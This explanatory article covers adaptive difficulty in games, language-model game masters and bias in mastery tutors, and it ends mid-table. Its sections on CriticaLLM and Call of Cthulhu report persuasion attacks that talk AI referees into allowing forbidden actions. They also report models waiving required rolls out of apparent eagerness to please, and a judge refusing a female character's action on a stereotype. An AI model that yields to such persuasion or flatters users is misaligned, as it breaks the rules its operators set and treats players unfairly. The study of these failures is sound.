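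Denisova and Cairns also conclude that a detailed description produced more immersion than a brief one, but the difference between those two groups was well within what chance would produce. It is safer to conclude that explaining the mechanism did no visible harm. The experiments also provide stronger evidence that a false statement can work than that it works as well as a true one, because with only 15 people in each group of the second experiment, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

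These results weaken the case for secrecy in single-player games. They also mean that a company can't treat favourable ratings after an announcement as proof that its system works, because the announcement alone may have raised the ratings. Denisova and Cairns say it would be malicious to sell a game by advertising features it doesn't have, and they recommend describing adaptive features truthfully.

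### Learning about it afterwards

Players who hear about an adjustment before starting can take it into account, but those who hear about it after winning have to reconsider a win they were already proud of. *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, studied participants who knew about a simple adjustment system before they played and others who did not.

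Players who knew that the difficulty was adjusted found the game 15% more challenging than those who didn't. A designer might have expected them to find it less challenging, since people who know that a game will help them could feel that they can't fail. Perhaps some of the players who knew thought the system was making the game harder when they did well.

In the same thesis, 22.6% of "achievers", competitive players who care most about accomplishment, said that learning about the system afterwards diminished their sense of achievement. The abstract doesn't report how much it diminished or how many achievers there were, and 22.6% could be as few as seven people out of 31. Even so, the result is some evidence that hiding the adjustment can spoil the achievement for players who later find out. It is weaker evidence against telling players in advance, because they never have to revise their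 view of what they accomplished. The thesis recommends mentioning difficulty adjustment in a game's marketing, so that people who dislike it can buy something else.

### People and simulated players in StarCraft II

*StarCraft II* is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) studied how players reacted to a computer opponent with superhuman abilities, such as issuing far more commands a minute than a person can. Only some players learned about these abilities beforehand. The disclosure concerned the opponent's strength, so the study applies only indirectly to difficulty adjustment.

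Most of the ratings came from invented players, called personas, whose responses the researchers generated with Gemini, Google's language model. Each persona had a fixed skill level, habits and biases. The researchers describe the statistics from these personas as preliminary. They also had 32 people play against the program. The table compares average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where trust means being willing to play the opponent again or rely on what it does.

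| Who gave the rating | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told | Trust, not told | Trust, told |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personas, novice to intermediate | 1.85 | 3.65 | 2.45 | 4.50 |
| Personas, expert | 1.55 | 3.45 | 1.70 | 4.35 |
| People, novice | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| People, intermediate | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| People, expert | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

The personas rated the opponent as much fairer when they knew it was superhuman, whereas people of all skill levels rated it as less fair. The personas' answers were also strangely uniform. Every expert persona in the undisclosed condition gave the opponent the worst possible score for toxicity (hostile or abusive behaviour), but people facing the undisclosed superhuman opponent gave it an average of 2 out of 5. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the personas exaggerated toxicity. Their paper is also inconsistent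 about whether the undisclosed opponent in the persona ratings was superhuman or of human strength.

The human ratings deserve only slightly more weight, because the researchers divided 32 people among three skill levels and three versions of the match, leaving fewer than four people in an average group. In a group that small, one person changing a rating from 5 to 1 would move the average by a point or more. Unlike the immersion experiments, though, these results raise the possibility that honesty affects trust and perceived fairness differently. Novices and experts trusted the opponent more when they knew what it was, but thought the match was less fair.

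### What a useful explanation could contain

In *Transparent and Adaptive Gaming*, Murphy and Bourazeri reviewed research on difficulty adjustment and on explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make a program's decisions understandable to people. They found that hardly anyone had combined the two, and argue that games should. They think unexplained adjustments can frustrate players and make a game seem less fair. In a story-driven role-playing game, they say, changes in difficulty also have to make sense within the plot. For example, if a feared warlord suddenly became easy to beat, the story would not make sense even if a menu explained the adjustment.

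An explanation should start with what the program measures. Players who know that a game counts only deaths can see that an evening of bad internet connections will make them look less skilled than they are. They can also see what the program ignores, which matters if it ignores skill and the company is using it to predict who will quit.

Disclosing the range of the adjustment helps players judge how much of a result is their own. Suppose a developer tells players that a racing game can slow rival cars by up to 5% but never changes the player's car. On a lap that normally takes 100 seconds, the maximum slowdown adds about 5.3 seconds to a rival's time. A player who wins a one-lap race by eight seconds then knows that the help can't explain the whole margin. If the developer had said only that the game "adapts to you", the same player couldn't rule out that the help decided the race.

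Players also need a way to turn the adjustment off. Some want a fixed challenge, and in the memory game study described earlier, people had more fun when they controlled the difficulty. The switch has to cover increases in difficulty as well as decreases, because a player may welcome help after a loss but dislike a game that gets harder after a win. This option is harder to offer in online matches. If one player opts out of an adjustment that affects both sides, the opponent's match changes too, so the choice has to apply to a whole playlist.

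All of this depends on the company telling the truth. After each match, a game could list the adjustments it made, so players could compare the list with what they experienced. For disputed claims, an independent engineer could inspect the code and publish the findings. Electronic Arts privately gave the plaintiffs something similar, but the plaintiffs' conclusion was of little use to other players, who couldn't see the evidence behind it.

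Researchers have tested very little of this on players. A call for papers in IEEE Transactions on Games, with a deadline of October 31, 2026, still includes the question of how transparency affects trust and perceived fairness.

### The argument for hiding the lever

Designers who conceal adjustments usually argue that people value a win less if they know the game helped, and that players will exploit any rule they can see. The first claim has some support from the Aalto thesis, though only about a fifth of achievers felt their success was diminished. The experiments by Denisova and Cairns measured immersion rather than pride, and a player can be absorbed in a game but later feel the win was unearned. Nobody in these studies had spent 40 hours reaching a final boss, and learning about hidden help would presumably hurt more after that much play.

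In the zombie game, some players who knew about the timer tried to exploit it to extend their time and shoot more toys. This gave them no obvious advantage. Players who knew how the timer worked averaged 384 points, compared with 408 for those who knew only that it adjusted and 336 for those who knew nothing about it. This was a weak test, though, because the rounds lasted about 90 seconds and half of the informed players had a timer that nothing could slow down.

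A company can also disclose a system without publishing instructions for beating it. It can say that the game may weaken enemies by up to 20% after repeated defeats, but leave out the exact number of defeats. Activision similarly describes how it uses skill but keeps its formulas secret. Reverse boosting makes this secrecy easier to justify in online matches than in single-player games, where losing on purpose has much the same effect as choosing easy mode but takes longer.

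Secrecy also does harm, partly to companies that are telling the truth. Players who know that some games adjust difficulty invisibly have no way to recognise one that doesn't. If the *FIFA* denial is accurate, Electronic Arts spent years defending itself against an accusation that its patent and puzzle game had made plausible.

For single-player games, the evidence therefore favours telling players in advance that difficulty is adjusted and letting them opt out. The studies were small, but they found no loss of immersion, and the clearest sign of disappointment came from players who learned about the adjustment too late to opt out.

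### Where players have money at stake

The evidence does not extend to games like Ultimate Team. Denisova and Cairns tested people who played alone for 20 minutes at most and spent nothing on the game. The adjustments were meant to give players a suitable challenge, and the players assumed that was their purpose. Several participants expressed reservations about using such a system in multiplayer games.

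Disclosure has a different effect when players have paid to improve their chances of winning. Suppose a player buys packs until their team is good enough to win 60% of matches instead of 50%. If a hidden system pulls results halfway back towards an even split, the team wins 55%, and the buyer gets half the improvement they paid for. Telling this person about the system would give them a reason to stop buying packs or ask for a refund, and it probably would not make the game more immersive. The sums can be large. The complaint against Electronic Arts cites an estimate that professionals at a 2019 *FIFA* tournament used teams worth about $27,000 on average.

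A company in this position also has more reason to hide the system or to describe only its flattering parts. In an earlier version of their study of easier boards, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023) wrote that makers of free games face "a pressing need to steer players toward premium purchases", which often means limiting the free content or making it less simple. A notice that the game "adapts to your skill" would be incomplete if the game also adapted to how likely a player is to pay. The placebo result makes such a notice more worrying, because reading it may itself make players enjoy the game more.

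A company could test how paying players respond to disclosure by fully explaining to a random half of them how the game adjusts difficulty, including whether it uses their spending or predictions that they will quit, and telling the rest nothing, as is usual. It would need to follow both groups for months and record purchases, refund requests and whether players still thought the game was fair. None of the experiments on disclosure has done this, and a company that expected sales to fall would have little reason to try it.

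## Language models as dungeon masters

The games described so far judge players by things a program can count, such as kills, failed attempts and days of play. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language, can also judge what players write. In a role-playing game run by such a model, players type whatever they want to try, as they would tell a human dungeon master. The model decides whether they can do it, how hard it is and what happens next.

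Suppose a player types that their character leaps from a roof onto a moving cart. The model has to judge whether the leap is possible. If it is possible but could fail, the model determines the odds, usually by setting a number the player must roll. It then describes the result and updates the game world to match, so that the character is either on the cart or lying in the street with a broken ankle.

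Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024), in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, tested language models as game masters in a role-playing game based on the film *Labyrinth*. A player rolls a six-sided die and succeeds by matching or beating a difficulty number that the game master sets. The player rolls two dice instead if one of the character's traits or flaws is relevant, keeping the higher for a trait and the lower for a flaw. At difficulty 4, the chance of success is 50% on one die, 75% with a relevant trait and 25% with a relevant flaw. If the game master decides that the action needs no roll, it succeeds automatically.

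These game masters don't usually keep an estimate of the player's skill. They rule on one action at a time, so the wording of a player's request can make the next challenge easier, as a record of wins and losses can in other games.

### From AI Dungeon to dice held in code

*AI Dungeon* (2019), one of the first games of this kind, used a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that had extra training for text adventures. The player typed an action and the model continued the story, without dice. Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, point out that the game also had no health points, no structured combat and no record of the state of the world. If a player typed that they had killed the dragon, no rule prevented it. Later versions let players choose among newer models, according to *Large Language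 Models and Games* (2024), but a newer model alone doesn't add the missing rules.

Other researchers kept a human dungeon master in charge and used a language model as an assistant. For *CALYPSO*, Zhu, Martin and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven dungeon masters, some of whom felt overwhelmed by looking up monsters in the middle of a game. The average monster entry is 374 words long, and one fight may involve several monsters. CALYPSO condensed these entries into short notes and let dungeon masters discuss ideas for a scene with ChatGPT. The researchers invited 71 players and dungeon masters to an online game and studied how they used the system over four months. Dungeon masters reported that some of its text was good enough to read aloud and some gave them rough ideas to develop. The system sometimes invented details, but players saw only what the dungeon master chose to pass on.

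A language model can influence a dungeon master's rulings even when the human has the final say. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (Dodd and Brown, 2026) analysed three seasons of *Adventure AI*, a podcast whose hosts play Dungeons & Dragons with help from ChatGPT, which they call Alex. The human dungeon master made all the rulings, but he once accepted negotiation as an answer to mind control because Alex had suggested it could work, even though he said he wouldn't normally allow it. Another error would also have made the game easier. Alex tended to hand out items that were too powerful, such as a magic staff with unlimited uses, and the dungeon master had to limit them.

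Song and colleagues moved the dice and the records into ordinary code. Their game master could call functions to roll dice, add a character to the scene, or use an item. If a player tried to drink a potion they didn't have, the function failed and the model had to narrate the failure. GPT-4 played both the game master and the players through 24 scenes in six versions of the system, and seven people rated the transcripts. The version with every function averaged 4.4 for consistency, compared with 3.5 for one that could see the same records but had no functions. Without a dice function, the game often stalled while the players and the game master waited for each other to roll. One rater complained that unrealistic moves got through too easily in the version with dice but no other functions.

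The model still had to call functions at the right times, and it often didn't. In 30 short tests, the best version updated the records correctly 46% of the time, and the version with every function did so 42% of the time. When GPT-4 rewrote the records without functions, it was correct 27% of the time.

*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) adds a check before anything enters the record. Each turn, the model writes the narration and a list of proposed changes, such as moving the player from the town square to the tavern. Code then checks that each change has the right format, that the character is allowed to make it, and that the rules permit it. *IF:CARGO*, a game that *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys, works similarly. Players state rules in their own words, the model translates them into a limited set of commands, and the game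 engine checks each command before carrying it out.

A check like this covers only what the record contains. In one 24-turn session of Huang and colleagues' game, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other because the record didn't say which hand it was. Code can also establish whether the player owns a potion, but not whether a tired guard would believe a particular lie, so the model still has to judge that. About five people have tested the system informally, and the researchers have planned a proper player study but not yet run it.

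### The static and agentic game masters

Jørgensen and colleagues built two versions of *ChatRPG*, a text game for one player. The static version sent GPT-4 a single long prompt containing its instructions and the whole conversation so far. In a pilot study with eight people, details such as the number of enemies changed without reason, and the game master sometimes lost track of an item the player had just picked up. These problems got worse as the conversation approached the maximum length the model could process at once.

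The second version is agentic: the model works in steps and can call tools. It divides the job between a Narrator, which tells the story, and an Archivist, which works in the background to record changes to characters and places. In a fight, the Narrator picks each side's chance of hitting and the severity of the damage from labels such as "low" and "medium". A tool then works out the blows, whereas in the first version the model simply announced who won.

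Twelve people aged 21 to 30, 11 men and one woman, played both versions and rated each on 14 measures. The researchers varied which version came first. The table shows half of the measures.

| Measure | Static | Agentic | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mastery | 0.68 | 2.33 | 0.004 |
| Goals and rules | 1.35 | 2.39 | 0.018 |
| Immersion | 1.64 | 2.42 | 0.034 |
| Coherent story | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.040 |
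| Likely to play again | 1.58 | 2.50 | 0.050 |
| Story adapted to the player | 1.42 | 2.27 | 0.175 |
| Autonomy | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0.194 |

The agentic version had the higher average on all 14 measures, and Jørgensen and colleagues count nine of the differences as statistically significant. One of the nine, the likelihood of playing again, has a p-value at the usual cutoff of 0.05. With 12 people and 14 tests, one or two of the significant results could easily be due to chance, but the ratings and the interviews both favoured the agentic version.

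Many players called the static version overly permissive, though when one tried to kick a ball, the story made their character trip. Another player liked that characters in the agentic version were "not just going to accept anything" and that it "doesn't just placate me". This strictness may partly explain the large rise in the mastery score, since success means more when the game can reject an action. But the agentic version also had a better memory and handled fights better, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

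Jørgensen and colleagues don't consider the problem solved. They plan a further tool to stop the model from accepting whatever players type.

### CriticaLLM's separate judge

*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model for refusals. The system runs a whole adventure under simplified Dungeons & Dragons rules. The players choose a theme and create characters, and the game-master model writes a plot and the first of three rooms. Code draws the maps and places the chests and enemies. The adventure ends when the party defeats the boss in the third room or dies. Larger parties face enemies with more health, armour and accuracy, but the fights don't adjust to how well the party plays.

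On each turn, a player moves up to a fixed distance and types an action. The text goes first to the judge model, which receives:

- the player's text
- the character's description and current condition
- what the character can see in the room
- the current state of the game

The judge answers questions about whether the action fits the situation, story, rules and theme, then labels it valid or invalid. A valid action goes to the game-master model, which describes what happens next; for an invalid one, the player gets a written reason. For example, a player standing beside a chest should be able to open it, but one across the room should be refused. In combat, a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether a valid action succeeds.

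The game-master model works from summaries, because the full text of an adventure would be too long or too slow to process. It receives the theme, a short version of the plot, a description of the room and the party, and the last three phases of play. The program also attaches notes to squares on the map. If someone smashes a statue, the program records this on that square and adds the note to the prompt when a player returns there, so the statue can't be smashed again.

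Nine experienced role-players volunteered to try the system and answered a questionnaire. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Question | No | Rather no | Rather yes | Yes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Did the judge reject an action as incoherent? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Were the rejections legitimate? | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Did the checks help immersion? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
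| Were the checks easy to bypass? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Was the story coherent? | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Did the players' choices have an impact? | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Did the system understand what players intended? | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Did anything behave strangely? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Six players said the judge's checks helped immersion, but none found its rejections fully legitimate. Most found the story coherent but felt that their choices had little or no effect on it. Berlaimont and colleagues blame the system's short memory and a conflict between protecting the original plot and changing it to suit the players. The judge protects the original plot, because one of its functions is to reject actions that don't fit the story.

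### The claim that the judge is robust

Six of the nine players found the checks fairly easy or easy to bypass. Berlaimont and colleagues nevertheless describe the judge as robust, based on a separate test of persuasion. They wrote ten prompts for each of eleven kinds of persuasion, such as flattery, all requesting actions the judge should forbid. They sent every prompt 20 times to each of four models, for 2,200 attempts per model. The judge usually refused, but the refusal rate varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 allowed these actions much more often than Gemma 2, although it is almost eight times as large, so developers can't assume that a larger model will resist persuasion better.

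The survey and the test don't necessarily conflict. The test measures how often a single attempt succeeds, but a player can keep trying. If a judge lets through 10% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries seven times has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Real players may do better, because each refusal comes with a reason that helps them reword the next attempt.

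The survey has weaknesses too. Some players may have meant that they got around a refusal they considered wrong, which is different from cheating. The survey also covered only nine people. Even if they were a random sample of experienced players, the true share who would find the checks easy to bypass could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. But they were playing the actual game, and most of them found the checks easy to bypass, so "robust" is too strong a word.

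### A refusal based on a character's sex

The judge also rejected actions it should have allowed. When a female character tried to leave the group and explore, it rejected the action because she was a girl and "it is not recommended that she explores the dungeon alone". It accepted the same action from a male character.

In another case, the judge stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical. Both rulings relied on an assumption from outside the game. The mistake about ghosts is a nuisance that needn't favour one player over another, but the mistake about women treats players differently depending on the characters they chose, and denies a player with a female character the freedom to explore that makes role-playing attractive.

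Berlaimont and colleagues report that such cases occurred but not how often. They could recognise the stereotype because the judge gave its reason. A model that sets the odds could do similar harm without anyone noticing. If it required female characters to roll at least 12 on a 20-sided die and male characters at least 10, female characters would have a 45% chance of success and male characters 55%. Players who saw only successes and failures would need to record hundreds of attempts to detect the difference, as with the suspected adjustments in *FIFA*.

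Developers can test for this much more easily by sending the judge the same action many times, changing only the character's sex, and comparing the rulings. They can also withhold the character's sex from the judge, since it seldom affects whether an action is possible, though names and pronouns in the player's text may still reveal it.

### Rule-following in 2026 models

CriticaLLM tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 (Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini), so its results are weak evidence of how newer models would perform. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on a narrower question. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a role-playing game about investigating horrors, a player must roll dice when an action's outcome is uncertain and failure would have serious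 consequences. Each model received a description of a situation and a player's action, and had to determine whether the action needed a roll. Experienced human players and game masters had reviewed the correct answers.

Each situation came with four versions of the same action, in which the player described it plainly, claimed to be an expert, gave a plausible but irrelevant reason why it would work, or played down the risk. The table shows how often, on average, the 22 models let the player succeed without a roll that the rules required.

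| How the player described the action | Required rolls waived |
|---|---:|
| Plainly | 3.6% |
| Playing down the risk | 6.8% |
| Claiming expertise | 9.6% |
| Giving an irrelevant reason | 17.1% |

Overall, the models skipped 9.3% of required rolls but called for a roll on only 0.08% of routine actions that didn't need one, so nearly all their mistakes favoured the player.

This leniency gives players who argue better odds than players who don't, even when their characters are equally capable. If every required roll has a 50% chance of success, a player who describes actions plainly will succeed about 52% of the time, and one who always adds an irrelevant reason about 59%. With GPT-5.4, the most lenient model in the test, the figures are 54% and 72%. The arguments in the test had no bearing on the rules, unlike the good arguments a human dungeon master may reward.

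Newer models weren't reliably stricter. GPT-5.5 waived 8% of required rolls, down from 21% for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 waived more than the older GPT-5, at 17%. The strictest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 from December 2025, waived 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 waived 3.6%. Two models designed to reason at length before answering did no better than the rest. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Luo and colleagues discuss as players and builders of games, so how well those models referee is still unknown.

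Some of the mistakes may come from ambiguity in the situations, which other language models wrote. Even with plain descriptions, the referees waived 6.7% of required rolls in situations written by Gemini but only 0.3% in those written by GPT-5.4. The referees also called for almost no unnecessary rolls, but this is less impressive because the researchers had made the routine actions free of risk.

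CriticaLLM's judge sometimes refused actions it should have allowed, whereas these models almost never required an unnecessary roll. This may be because the judge had to look for violations and sometimes found ones that weren't there, while the other models could please the player by not requiring a roll. If so, adding a strict judge to a lenient game master wouldn't make their errors cancel out, because a player could be refused a harmless action and then succeed at a dangerous one without rolling.

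Agreement with human referees doesn't guarantee consistency. *AI Native Games* (2026) warns that language models' rulings may vary at random, such as when a spell works once and later fails under similar conditions. If a model allows an action 80% of the time, two players who each try it once will get different rulings 32% of the time.

The developer's instructions also affect what a model produces. In *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?*, Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin (2025) had a small model write commands for players in combat. When they revised the instructions, the share of commands that named a valid attack, spell and target rose from 55% to 92%. Writing commands differs from refereeing, but if rulings are similarly sensitive to instructions, a developer could change the difficulty for everyone by editing a sentence that players never see.

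### Trusting a referee that wants to please

Chen and colleagues suspect that the leniency comes from training models to please their users. When a player claims that a jump will succeed, the referee is supposed to check the claim, but the model may treat it as the next line of a story they are writing together. Players may enjoy this until they notice it. Then they have reason to doubt their wins, just as they would if they discovered that a shooting game had been secretly weakening its enemies.

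Players may also start studying the AI game master instead of playing the game. *Large Language Models in Game Development* (Johnson, Thethi and colleagues, 2026) describes two games that seven students built at the University of Calgary. In one of them, *Wizdom Run*, a language model writes quiz questions from a player's own study notes, and correct answers restore the magical energy needed to cast spells. One developer found a simple maths question whose answer options were all wrong. Another found that some questions labelled medium or hard felt easy. A third said such errors mean that players aren't learning but "just trying to figure out how the AI thinks".

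That remark is a developer's prediction about players. The study draws on written reflections by five developers and didn't test the games on outside players. But the prediction is plausible, because guessing what the model will accept is a sensible strategy when its rulings stand even if they are wrong. In CriticaLLM, a player who rewords a reasonable action until the judge accepts it is already doing this. Students have the same incentive when language models grade their schoolwork.

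Human game masters aren't always consistent either. Some roll their dice behind a screen and ignore results that would spoil the story, and dungeon masters disagree about whether it is fair to change a monster's health during a fight. Chen and colleagues left persuasion and other social skills out of their test because human rulings on them vary so much. *At the Head of the Table* (2022), a study of fan discussions, found four views of the game master's role, which it labels Fan, Challenger, Grown-Up and Demiurge. Some game masters also abuse their power, and *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs* analyses stories that players have posted about them on social media.

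So a language model doesn't have to be perfect to be fairer than some people, but it bends the rules for different reasons. A human dungeon master may ignore a die roll because a new player has had a miserable evening, and can explain the decision if someone objects. The models in the *Call of Cthulhu* test gave the most help to players who offered a bad argument, whether or not they needed it.

*AI Native Games* recommends giving players reasons tied to the state of the game, for example that a door stayed shut because its lock is magical, or that a character refused because they don't trust the player. Players can then work out what to try next. If code holds the records, they can also check the reason against them, for example by confirming whether they own a key. This works less well for judgement calls, because no record shows whether a bluff was convincing. For those rulings, a game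 could show the difficulty number and the reason for it before the player rolls, so the player can object or try something else.

### The objection about shared creation

Some players would object to even a perfectly fair automatic dungeon master. Andrade (2026), in *ChatGPT, LLMs, and Automating the Fun Out of Roleplaying*, argues that people play these games to invent things together. In Andrade's own campaign, each player made up a home country and a reason their character couldn't return to it. One character couldn't go home because her family's heir was missing. Many sessions later, during a fight, enemy soldiers recognised the coat of arms on her shield and let slip a clue about the heir. The fight mattered to the players because they had created what was at stake. Andrade is responding partly to Chris Cocks, chief executive of Hasbro, which owns the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons.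 Cocks said that all of the 30 or 40 people he regularly plays with use AI for campaigns, characters or story ideas.

The studies give this objection some support. Six of CriticaLLM's nine players felt that their choices had little or no impact. Berlaimont and colleagues had each of their four models write 200 plots with the same theme and main characters. Each model's plots had an average similarity above 0.7, on a measure where 1 means practically the same content. In the first season of *Adventure AI*, the players reached the final villain, a fictional version of Alex, but rival characters had already beaten it. The villain then woke up and destroyed the party in a nearly unwinnable fight. ChatGPT had written the twist, but the human dungeon master had to deal with the players' complaints that they had lost control of the story.

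Across the podcast's three seasons, however, the hosts praised Alex's ideas far more often than they criticised them, and they valued being surprised. But they had chosen to make a show about playing with AI, so they were probably more tolerant of its faults than most groups. The objection is also weaker for people who have no group. Jørgensen and colleagues designed *ChatRPG* for solo players, who might otherwise have no dungeon master.

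Andrade objects to a model doing the inventing, however well it does it, so better models won't resolve the objection. A group that shares this view could still use a model to keep records and rule on actions, while doing all the inventing themselves. That would reverse the arrangement in *Adventure AI*, where ChatGPT supplied most of the ideas and a person made the rulings. It would also leave the rulings to a model, and the tests have found leniency and bias in models' rulings.

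## Mastery tutors and the students they misjudge

A mastery tutor is a program that gives a student exercises on a skill until it estimates that they have learned it, then moves on to the next. Like an adaptive game, it adjusts to performance, but it mainly changes how much practice each student gets. A well-known example is the Cognitive Tutor, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Carnegie Learning publishes the current version under the name MATHia. Stinar, Lee and colleagues report in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* that more than 500,000 students in American middle and high schools use MATHia.

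If the tutor stops the exercises too early, the student starts the next topic without a skill that topic may require, while stopping too late wastes the student's time on something they already know.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method MATHia uses to estimate what a student knows, in 1994. The model assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. As *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* notes, it also typically assumes that students never forget a skill they have mastered. Each skill has four parameters:

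- prior knowledge: the chance that a student knows the skill before the first exercise
- learning (T): the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it during one exercise
- slip (S): the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly
- guess (G): the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly

Let L be the current estimate that the student knows the skill, which starts at the prior. After each answer, the program calculates K, the chance that the student already knew the skill when answering:

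after a correct answer: K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: K = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise:

new L = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose the prior is 0.30, slip is 0.10, guess is 0.20 and learning is 0.15. If the first answer is correct, K = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. Learning adds 0.34 × 0.15 = 0.05, so the new estimate is 0.71. A second correct answer raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. The tutor typically moves a student on when the estimate reaches 0.95, the mastery threshold, so this student finishes after three exercises.

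If the first answer is wrong, K is only 0.05, but learning adds 0.14, so the estimate falls only to 0.19. Most of this estimate comes from the assumption that the student learned something from the exercise they got wrong. The learning parameter therefore matters a lot for students who make mistakes, and it is the parameter most likely to differ between fast and slow learners.

### One set of parameters for everyone

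Developers usually fit the four parameters to answers from many students, so a learning rate of 0.15 may be an average that few students match. The next table compares a fast learner whose true rate is 0.30 with a slow learner whose true rate is 0.05 when both give the same answers.

| Answers so far | Fast learner's true estimate | Tutor's estimate for both | Slow learner's true estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
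| Wrong | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, right | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The tutor moves both students on after their third correct answer, although the fast learner passed the threshold after two and the slow learner needs another exercise.

Corbett and Anderson noticed this problem when they introduced the method. When they adjusted the parameters to each student's error rate, the model predicted test scores better. In later experiments, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the adjusted model had predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

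Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used simulated students to find out why. They counted an outcome as equitable if fast and slow learners reached the same level of knowledge, even if the slow learners needed more time. In their first simulation, fast learners had a 30% chance of learning the skill at each exercise and slow learners had a 5% chance. They fitted one model to a mixture of both groups, with a resulting learning rate of about 10%, then used it to teach 5,000 students of each kind. They also tried a separate model for each group, with the correct parameters, and a simpler rule that moves students on after several correct answers in a row.

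| Rule for moving on | Slow learners who lacked the skill | Fast learners who lacked the skill | Unneeded exercises, slow | Unneeded exercises, fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One shared model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Separate, correct models | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The averages for unneeded exercises cover only students who learned the skill. Separate models nearly closed the gap and saved fast learners about two exercises each. Requiring five correct answers in a row also nearly closed it, but roughly doubled the unneeded practice. Even the shared model was much fairer than giving everyone the same number of exercises. To match the shared model's gap with a fixed number, a teacher would have to assign about 46 unneeded exercises per student on average.

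Even a 5.5% failure rate can matter because, as Doroudi and Brunskill point out, such gaps can grow as later material builds on earlier skills. If a course has 20 skills and the errors are independent, 68% of slow learners would finish lacking at least one skill, compared with 6% of fast learners.

### When learning is gradual

Using separate parameters for fast and slow learners did not help in the second simulation, in which students learned gradually. Each exercise slightly raised the chance of a correct answer, and fast learners improved at twice the rate of slow ones. When the shared model classified students as having mastered the skill, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. With separate models for the two groups, the figures fell to 45% and 56%, so the gap was still 11 percentage points and both groups were further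 from mastery.

This happened because Bayesian knowledge tracing cannot represent a half-learned skill. When Doroudi and Brunskill fitted it to students who were improving gradually, the estimated slip rates were 41% to 45%. Under that model, a student who gets about half the answers right may fully know the skill and keep making careless mistakes.

The researchers then used the additive factor model, which assumes gradual improvement and estimates each student's ability and learning rate during practice. Both groups reached about a 96% chance of answering correctly. At the simulation's learning rates, a typical slow learner would need about 99 exercises to reach 95%, and a typical fast learner about 49. When the researchers used the additive factor model on the first simulation's students, almost all of them finished with the skill, but slow learners did an average of 19 unneeded exercises.

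Fitting parameters to each student therefore helps only if the model is right about how people learn. Real students probably learn some things suddenly and others gradually, and the simulations can't show how often tutors misjudge them. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, also count wasted time as unfair. They define an equitable tutor as one that brings every student to the greatest possible knowledge in the least time, and they propose a model that adapts to each student during use.

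### Group differences in real classrooms

Audits of MATHia have found little overall bias in how accurately Bayesian knowledge tracing predicts students' answers. In 2024, Zambrano and colleagues found nearly equal accuracy across demographic groups. *Module 1*, a teaching case study about that audit, gives the sample as 5,856 students at 12 schools in one city.

Stinar and colleagues used records from 8,549 students in one school district to compare the weakest quarter of readers with the rest. A program had estimated each student's reading ability from their first few exercises. The tutor was about equally accurate for both groups on average, but its accuracy differed on certain skills. The weaker readers also had a lower rate of mastery based on first answers, 69% compared with 78%.

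Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the tutor is measuring mathematical skill. If a student misreads a word problem, the tutor lowers its estimate of that skill and assigns more of the same exercises. It may correctly predict that the student will get the next one wrong, but the student may need help with the wording instead.

Some newer systems use deep knowledge tracing, in which a neural network predicts a student's next answer from their history. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 15.9 million answers from the mathematics platform Eedi. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

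| Model | Overall AUC | Gap for poorer pupils |
|---|---:|---:|
| DKT | 0.765 | −0.018 |
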